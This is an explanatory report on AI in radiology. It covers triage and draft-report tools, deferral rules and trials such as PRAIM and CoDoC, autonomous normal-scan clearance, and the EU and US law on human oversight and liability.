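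SimonMed (2026), an American imaging chain, says its average reporting time for X-rays showing a fracture fell by 84% after it introduced AI prioritisation. The company compared different years instead of randomly chosen days, and reporting also became faster for X-rays without fractures, so something other than the reordered queue may have contributed.

The British trial also recorded how the radiologist and the AI had each classified the X-rays of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer.

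| Radiologist's report | AI's result | Patients with lung cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The radiologists called the X-rays of 86 of these patients normal. If the AI had cleared normal X-rays alone at this setting, it would have cleared 55 of the patients, including 22 whose X-rays the radiologist had called abnormal. The lower count does not make the AI the better reader, because it disagreed with the radiologists on 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing to act on in 81% of them.

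Triage can also determine who acts on a scan first. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a clinic in Singapore where the family doctor may act at once on an X-ray that the AI classifies as normal, and a radiologist reports it by the next day. Radiologists report X-rays classified as abnormal the same day. If the AI wrongly classifies an X-ray as normal, the patient may go home untreated, but the radiologist can correct the mistake a day later.

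### AI as author of a draft report

Generative models can draft a whole report for a radiologist to edit and sign. At the 2025 RSNA conference, Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong cited a prospective trial of nearly 12,000 chest X-rays. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports that the drafts cut the time per X-ray from about 189 seconds to 160, with no significant difference in the quality of the final reports. Hong's own study found unsupported statements in up to 20% of AI-written reports. Another speaker, Warren Gefter of the University of Pennsylvania, gave the example of a chest X-ray report that described an artificial hip.

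A radiologist can easily delete an obvious error from an AI-drafted report, such as an artificial hip in a chest report. Omissions are harder to notice, because a radiologist who only checks the sentences in the draft will not find them. When SimonMed tested a drafting model on its own patients, the model detected 62.6% of lung nodules and would have left the rest out of its drafts. Further training on local scans raised detection to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity.

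The American company Mosaic Clinical Technologies compared AI drafts with radiologists' original reports on 237,905 past X-rays and CT scans. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reports that, across 50 conditions, the drafts contained on average about 40% additional findings that experts confirmed. Mosaic did not subtract findings that the radiologist reported and the draft omitted. The experts also reviewed only cases where at least one of the two reports mentioned a finding, so disease that both missed did not count. The original radiologists worked without AI, so the comparison does not show how good a report is after a radiologist has edited a draft.

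The FDA has given some of these models breakthrough designation, which speeds up its review but does not permit sale. A chest X-ray model from Mosaic's laboratory, Cognita, received it in March 2026. By late June, the agency had given it to two devices that draft chest X-ray reports, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). Aidoc (2026) announced a designation in June for its drafting tool, First Read. It covers only four life-threatening findings, and the radiologist keeps final approval.

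### When to send a case to the clinician

Instead of giving AI the same role in every case, a hospital can decide case by case whether the AI or a clinician should give the answer. Learning to defer is a way to derive that decision from past cases. The software sends a case to the clinician when:

expected cost of the AI's error > expected cost of the clinician's error + cost of the clinician's time

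Suppose an AI would clear a mammogram, and the woman's chance of having cancer, given the AI's score, is p. Let a reading by a clinician cost 2 units, an unnecessary recall 20 and a missed cancer 1,000. The clinician misses 20% of cancers and recalls 4% of healthy women. The expected costs are then:

AI clears the scan: 1,000p

clinician reads the scan: 0.2 × 1,000p + 0.04 × 20 × (1 − p) + 2

| Chance of cancer (p) | Cost if the AI clears it | Cost if a clinician reads it | Better choice |
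|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 3.0 | AI |
| 0.35% | 3.5 | 3.5 | Equal |
| 1% | 10.0 | 4.8 | Clinician |

The AI should therefore clear scans with a chance of cancer below about 0.35%. If a shortage of radiologists raised the cost of a reading to 10 units, the limit would rise to about 1.35%.

The rule differs from ordinary abstention because it also depends on how well the clinician would do. Suppose clinicians miss 90% of cancers in a particular kind of faint image. At a 1% chance of cancer, the expected loss would be 11.8 units for a clinician's reading and still 10 for clearing the scan. The AI should keep the case even though it is uncertain, because the clinician would add too little. A third option, such as an MRI scan, might be better than either.

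### CoDoC and later work

The best-known medical version is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023. It works with an existing AI model. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, but not the images. From these it learns the range of scores in which clinicians have been more reliable than the model. New cases in that range go to the clinician, and the model decides the others.

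On past mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed the same number of cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers also combined it with five commercial AI systems for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. With three of them, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% compared with the AI or the clinicians alone, without missing more cases.

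These results assume that clinicians would read the remaining cases as they did when they read all of them. In practice, they would see fewer normal scans and know that each case had been difficult for the AI, which could change how often they suspect disease. Measuring this effect would require a trial that puts the rule into use.

A rule fitted to one group of clinicians may also suit another badly. In a hospital with many trainees, the AI should keep some cases that an expert would handle better than the AI would. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor et al., 2024) presents a method that adjusts to an unfamiliar person from a few of that person's past decisions. The Dutch mammography study described earlier used a simpler rule, based on the AI's uncertainty alone.

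### When the AI's confidence is wrong

The rule fails if the AI's estimates are wrong on new data. Suppose a new scanner makes the model give a 0.1% chance of cancer to scans where the true chance is 1%. Under the rule, the AI clears these scans because the estimated cost of doing so is 1.0, compared with 3.0 for clinician review, but the real costs are 10.0 and 4.8. In 10,000 such scans, the AI would miss all 100 cancers, 80 of which clinicians would have found.

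The hospital might mistake this for a success, because clinicians have fewer scans to read and nobody checks the ones that contain the errors. Estimating a 1% chance when the true chance is 0.1% wastes clinicians' time but is easier to notice. CoDoC has the same weakness, even though it uses ranges of scores instead of probabilities. If it sends clinicians the scans that score between 0.2 and 0.7, and the new scanner halves every score, a scan that would have scored 0.3 now scores 0.15 and never reaches them.

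A hospital can refit the rule to local cases, but using the rule removes some of the data needed to refit it. Clinicians no longer give an opinion on the cases that the AI decides, so the hospital cannot compare the two on those cases. The hospital could solve this by sending a random sample of them to clinicians anyway, but that would use up some of the time saved.

### PRAIM

The largest test of AI in routine breast screening is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published in 2025. It included 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use Vara's AI for that examination. The software labelled 59.4% of examinations clearly normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted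 the radiologist to look again.

The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used the AI. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in that group and 5.7 in the other, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the other. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal.

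Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups may have differed from the start. If radiologists used it slightly more often for mammograms that looked suspicious, the AI group could have a higher detection rate even if AI had no effect on detection.

| | Women | Cancers | Share read with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious at first sight | 20,000 | 400 | 65% |
| Other | 80,000 | 200 | 55% |

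The AI group then has 57,000 women and 370 cancers, or 6.5 per 1,000. The other group has 43,000 women and 230 cancers, or 5.3 per 1,000. The AI group's rate is 21% higher, a larger difference than the one in PRAIM, even though AI use did not cause any of it.

The researchers tried to remove this bias by adjusting for which radiologists had read each mammogram and for the AI's prediction, which the software had calculated in both groups. In the example, comparing only mammograms that looked equally suspicious would remove the false difference. But the adjustment cannot correct for anything a radiologist notices that the AI's prediction does not reflect, such as a symptom the woman mentioned.

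MASAI supports the finding that AI increases detection, because it randomly assigned women and found a similar increase. How much the extra detection in PRAIM helped women is less certain. The rate of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to Dr. Web. This increase accounts for about 60% of the extra cancers, so overdiagnosis is a more serious concern than in MASAI's final results. The company also had a direct interest in the result, since Bunk is its chief technology officer.

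### ChestLink since 2022

In 2022, ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, became the first radiology product certified in Europe to report scans without a radiologist. It issues a report when it finds a chest X-ray normal and sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. Oxipit said the software had made no "clinically relevant" errors in pilot programmes, according to The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. The company recommended that each new site first test ChestLink on past scans, then use it under supervision before letting it work alone.

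Finnish researchers tested it on 9,579 past X-rays from primary care. It sent 99.8% of the abnormal X-rays to a radiologist and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones, according to Oxipit. The published totals imply that it cleared about 1,700 X-rays, of which roughly 10 (0.6%) were abnormal. Oxipit says none of the misses was critical.

Oxipit reports that in validation on about 20,000 X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of them, with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year and spends three to four minutes on each, so clearing that share without a reading would save roughly 170 to 310 hours annually. But Leiden had not moved to autonomous reporting, because Dutch law requires a physician to validate results.

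Oxipit expected the first healthcare organisations to be using ChestLink autonomously by 2023, but there seem to be no published error counts from hospitals where it works without a radiologist. The evidence on its safety therefore comes mainly from tests in which a person also read the X-rays.

When AI clears normal scans without a radiologist, a hospital can usually reduce misses only by having it clear fewer scans. Studies of autonomous chest X-ray reading have found specificities of only 28% to 67% at sensitivities above 99%, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. The AI's misses may also be more serious than a radiologist's. RSNA described a study of 1,961 X-rays in which an AI tool missed critical findings less often than the original reports had, but its mistakes were on average more serious for the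 patient. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thought this was because radiologists take the patient's situation into account.

The Swedish company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra (2026). In November, Sectra said it planned to seek FDA clearance for some of its AI applications. As of early December 2026, no radiology product appears to have US authorisation to issue reports without a radiologist. The FDA authorised an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease in 2018, so it does not reject autonomous AI in principle.

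### Autonomous reading of mammograms

In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for an AI that clears normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. Each remaining examination must be read by at least one radiologist. The certificate does not cover women with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence for the certification, but radiologists in PRAIM read every examination, including those the AI labelled normal. They found 20 cancers in the examinations labelled normal, about 1% of all cancers in the AI group. An autonomous system with the same settings would have missed these 20, along with any that the radiologists also overlooked.

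A Norwegian study of stored images gives a less favourable estimate. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a proposal in which AI reads first and sends only high-risk examinations to radiologists. On 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, about 16 cancers would be missed per 100,000 women screened.

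Vara's certified product includes a monitoring system that tracks equipment and daily performance signals at each site. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every scan there. This should catch a new scanner or a sudden change in the share of scans cleared, but it can't quickly catch a gradual fall in sensitivity, because a missed cancer may not be found for two years.

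### The case for and against autonomy

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in the journal Radiology in 2025 that AI and radiologists should have separate tasks instead of working together on the same image. They proposed three arrangements, according to Kent Hospitals. AI can work before the radiologist starts, for example by compiling a patient history from clinical notes. It can work after the radiologist, for example by turning a finished report into an explanation for the patient. Or the hospital can assign some cases to AI and others to people, as MASAI partly did. Rajpurkar and Topol would give an AI more responsibility in stages, as hospitals do with doctors in training.

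The argument for separate tasks is that they avoid both automation bias and the neglect of correct advice. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this. Radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own so poorly that the researchers concluded a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or the radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist with AI. However, separating the tasks also gives up the chance for one reader to correct the other. The 204 cancers found through alerts in PRAIM show that such corrections can be valuable.

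In a debate with Gefter at the 2025 RSNA conference, Saurabh Jha, a chest radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that a chest X-ray is now a data point for managing patients, like a white blood cell count. He noted that no pathologist confirms each automated count. For portable X-rays of hospital patients, he would have the AI report only the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a pneumothorax. According to Klenske, Jha asked what the point of using AI is if a radiologist has to check every X-ray.

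Gefter replied that current AI lacks the reasoning and knowledge of context to interpret complex cases, and that it would need reliable real-time drift detection, which does not exist. Hong, who judged the debate, added that different AI systems produce completely different reports on the same X-ray. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America objected that AI was too inconsistent and often did worse on patients outside the places where developers built it. The college has since begun accrediting facilities that use AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

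Jha's comparison is weaker than it appears because automated blood counting is closer to deferral with regular quality control than to AI that reads every X-ray alone. Laboratories regularly test their blood counters on samples with known values, and the machines flag unusual samples for a person to examine under a microscope. A hospital could similarly test its AI at regular intervals on X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, but these stored images would not reveal a problem with new patients or a new scanner.

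The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Gefter accepts that AI does well at identifying normal X-rays and at screening for tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. He also suggests letting it handle findings it is certain about. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that opposes fully autonomous medical AI, also describes identifying normal X-rays as a suitable task for AI.

Nash and colleagues warn that if AI takes over normal scans, reading only difficult ones could tire radiologists and change their sense of what is normal. They add that trainees need normal scans to learn from. "Normal" also has no agreed definition, and an X-ray that is unremarkable for an elderly patient with lung disease might be worrying in a young patient. Patients with normal X-rays may still need further tests, such as a CT scan for a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss.

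Hospitals would also lose a check that now reveals errors, the comparison of the AI's result with a radiologist's report. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. If an AI clears 4,000 a year and 0.6% are abnormal, a 10% sample would contain two or three errors on average. If the error rate doubled, the sample would contain about five, too small a difference to detect reliably in a year. Radiologists would detect the change if they read all 4,000, but that would use up the time autonomous reading was meant to save.

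## What the law requires of human oversight and who is liable

The law governs whether a hospital may let AI clear scans without a radiologist and who pays if the AI misses a cancer. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require human oversight of most medical imaging AI from August 2028. The United States has no equivalent law. The FDA regulates the device, and malpractice law mostly determines whether the clinician used it with enough care.

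### Devices covered by the AI Act

Most of the Act's requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI medical devices meet this test, including diagnostic imaging software. The exceptions are mainly low-risk devices that makers can certify themselves.

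A company has to comply with both the Act and the device law. The Act calls the company that makes the system the provider and the hospital that uses it the deployer, and gives them different duties.

### Article 14 on human oversight

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

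- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The article requires a provider to help radiologists stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that they catch the AI's errors. In the experiments described earlier, radiologists who watched a video about the weaknesses of medical AI still followed wrong suggestions about as often as others. *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes the awareness requirement as hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address bias caused by the system's design and the context of its use. The hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, and this may matter more than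 a warning in the manual.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to check every result. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. An autonomous product such as ChestLink could therefore probably comply if staff monitored it and could switch it off, although national law may require more.

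Stopping a system safely also requires spare staff. In MASAI's interim results, AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. If a screening unit had only enough radiologists for the smaller number, switching off the AI would give them about 80% more readings to do. Women would wait longer for results, or the unit would be reluctant to use the stop button.

### Article 15 on accuracy and robustness

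A high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum accuracy and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

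A model's accuracy depends on the data it is tested on. The pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues, for example, did much better on its internal test than on data from Indiana. But Article 15 does not specify which kind of test the declared accuracy figure must come from. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy. However, a provider that has never tested its model on a particular scanner may not know that the scanner causes problems.

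Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The rule applies to systems that keep learning after sale. It does not obviously cover a fixed model that misses cancers in patients whom the hospital then records as healthy, even if those records help train the next model.

### Article 26 on the hospital's duties

The hospital must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also tell staff and their representatives before it introduces the system.

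The hospital must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The usefulness of this duty depends on how well the hospital measures the system's performance. Even a clinic that tracks missed cancers can take years to confirm a fall in sensitivity, and one that never compared the AI's results with later diagnoses might have no reason to suspect a problem.

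Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, because a missed cancer can take years to be found. If a woman's cancer appeared a year after her mammogram, a hospital that had deleted its logs after six months could not find out what result the AI had given.

Article 26 gives patients less protection than staff. Its duty to tell people that AI is helping to make decisions about them applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including certain systems in employment and law enforcement. Most imaging AI is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so this rule would not require the hospital to inform patients, though other laws may.

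### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Official Journal of the European Union*, L series, 24 July 2026, as cited in ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*). It has been in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The requirements for AI in medical devices, originally due in August 2027, now apply from 2 August 2028, and those for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.

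The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also weakens a general duty to train staff about AI. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge, but now have to take measures to help them develop it. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained.

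Many products will be exempt from the new requirements for longer. A company that puts a particular model of its system on the EU market before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline may also cover systems intended for some public hospitals.

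This exemption gives companies a reason to leave older products unchanged, although a model may need retraining when scanners or patients change. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. If it does, a company that retrains an old model to correct a fault will take on legal duties it could have avoided by leaving the fault in place.

### The revision of EU device law

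The requirements may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's medical device regulations (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Taylor Wessing explains that the proposal would make device law the main set of rules for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent.

Industry had already sought to have the AI requirements moved into device law through the Omnibus. Parliament supported the move, but the Council's preference for parallel rules prevailed, according to the trade body MedTech Europe. The Omnibus lets the Commission lift particular requirements of the Act where device law already gives equivalent protection. Until the Commission does so, companies must comply with both sets of rules.

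EU member states have not agreed on a position. In June 2026, several supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, while some wanted to give the Commission more power to set AI requirements within device law, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules specifically for medical AI. It also wants healthcare institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council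 would follow. Hospitals can therefore expect some oversight duty in 2028, but they don't yet know which law will contain it or exactly what it will require.

### FDA clearance

In the US, most imaging AI reaches the market through the 510(k) route. The maker picks a device already on the market, called the predicate, that has the same intended use. If the new device works differently, the maker must show that the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate, a low- or moderate-risk device can go through the De Novo route and then serve as a predicate for later devices.

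The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. As with any "no worse" standard, small losses in performance can then accumulate over several replacements. The FDA can limit this risk by setting performance requirements for a whole type of device.

Clearance covers the use the maker states for the device, which also sets the clinician's role. Triage software, for example, is typically cleared on the condition that a radiologist still reads every scan. A hospital that stopped reading the scans the software ranked low would be using it outside its authorised purpose, which would probably weaken the hospital's defence if a patient sued.

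### Updates and monitoring in the US

A device maker normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which discourages retraining. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency's August 2025 guidance describes three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a retrained model passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it without another application.

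A plan's value depends on its tests. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal scores on internal tests could behave differently on images from a new camera, so a worse version could pass under a plan that relies on such tests. The law does prevent one kind of gradual decline, because a competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, not with one the maker later changed under the plan.

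In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. It recommends that makers describe their data, report performance in different patient groups, explain how users will interact with the device, and plan how to monitor it after sale. The draft was issued for comment and did not bind makers.

The FDA asked for public comment by 1 December 2025 on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures to use, how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The agency presented this as a request for information, not a proposed rule, so in practice the monitoring of many devices already in use depends on what makers and hospitals choose to do.

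This kind of guidance is for device makers. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but no FDA rule equivalent to Article 26 requires them to assign a trained overseer or check the AI's accuracy. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed rarely looks like an injury caused by a device, so injury reports are a poor way to detect a drop in the AI's sensitivity.

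### Decision support software

Some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device in the US. To qualify for this exemption, it must let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA relaxed its policy in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device requirements merely because a program gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

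The change has little effect on imaging AI because the law excludes software that analyses medical images from the exemption. It matters more for programs that work from health records. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so, which experiments give reason to doubt. A single recommendation may also be easier to accept without thought than a list of options, though the mammography and X-ray experiments did not compare the two.

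### How mock jurors judge a missed bleed

To win a malpractice case in the US, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused harm. A breach means falling below the standard of a reasonably careful clinician. Few courts have yet ruled on radiologists who used AI, so researchers have studied how ordinary people might judge them.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in NEJM AI, described to participants a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Participants were more likely to side with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed (about 73%) than when the radiologist had not used AI (56%) or when the AI had missed it too (50%).

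An experiment published in Nature Health in March 2026 tested whether changing how radiologists work could reduce this effect. Its 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If half the participants judged each version, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

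The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so participants were responding to the effort and not to the result. This gives hospitals an incentive to have radiologists read each scan twice and record that they did. Reading twice may also help patients if the first reading comes before the AI's output. But the legal benefit could encourage a quick second look that finds nothing and serves mainly as a defence in court.

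The larger risk is that radiologists will follow the AI's alerts to protect themselves from lawsuits. When a disease is rare, most alerts are false alarms. A radiologist gains nothing legally by correctly dismissing them, but dismissing a correct alert leaves a written record that the AI was right. Healthy people sent for an unnecessary scan rarely sue. The legally safest course is therefore to order more tests, even when the alert is probably wrong.

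Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong might reduce this pressure. In some versions of the 2025 experiment, participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. But neither experiment can predict verdicts, because real jurors hear competing expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end without a verdict. Hospitals and insurers may still change their policies because they fear what a jury would do.

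### Claims against the maker

A patient can also sue the company that made the AI. In the US, the Supreme Court has largely blocked state-law claims against makers of devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, but it has generally allowed claims against makers of devices cleared through the less demanding 510(k) process. Most imaging AI is cleared through 510(k), so its makers can face such claims. The patient still has to show that the product was defective or the warnings inadequate, and that this caused the harm. If a radiologist also read the scan, the maker can argue that the radiologist should have caught the error.

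The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to bring claims against software makers. It counts software as a product, and patients do not have to prove negligence by the maker. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers defects that arise from later updates under the maker's control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

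A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A missed cancer does not by itself prove a defect, since every diagnostic test misses some. A patient would have a stronger case if the model missed far more cancers than its instructions stated, or if the maker knew that it failed on images from a common scanner and did not warn hospitals. Records of local tests could be decisive evidence in such a case.

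In 2022 the Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Negligence claims against hospitals and doctors therefore remain mostly a matter of national law, and patients may have to prove more in some countries than in others.

### Overseers who take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

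In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was crossing the road with a bicycle, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

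The driver was clearly at fault, but the case shows that the law can punish an operator who fails to pay attention much more harshly than the company that designed a job in which attention was likely to lapse.

A radiologist who signs off AI results could be in a similar position. In the NHS experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they worked without it. If a hospital introduces such a system, gives radiologists less time per scan and names them as the safeguard, they will miss more of these cancers and remain legally responsible for missing them. The hospital can say it complied with a rule on human oversight even if the oversight finds very little.

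Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader version of this criticism in a 2022 study of policies on government algorithms. Green argued that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours Green's alternative of institutional oversight, in which the organisation that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify and evaluate it, and a democratic body would then review and approve the decision.

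The case for keeping a named person involved is that someone must be able to act when the system fails. A radiologist may notice within an hour that the AI is flagging every scan from a new machine, long before a monitoring report arrives. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis also needs someone who can explain what happened, correct the record and arrange treatment. Software can't be held accountable by a patient or a medical regulator, and a distant company may not know the case.

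This argument supports having a person in charge, but not blaming that person for every error. Stopping a faulty system requires authority, monitoring data and enough staff to work without it, so that duty fits a department head better than a radiologist who is busy reading scans. Article 26 could support dividing responsibility this way, because it requires hospitals to give overseers authority and support. No court has yet decided whether "support" includes enough time to read a scan properly.

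The case for making the developer responsible is stronger when no clinician sees the image. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye test that the FDA authorised in 2018, has said it accepts this liability. That gives the company a financial reason to find errors, though an injured patient would still have to prove that the wrong result caused the harm.
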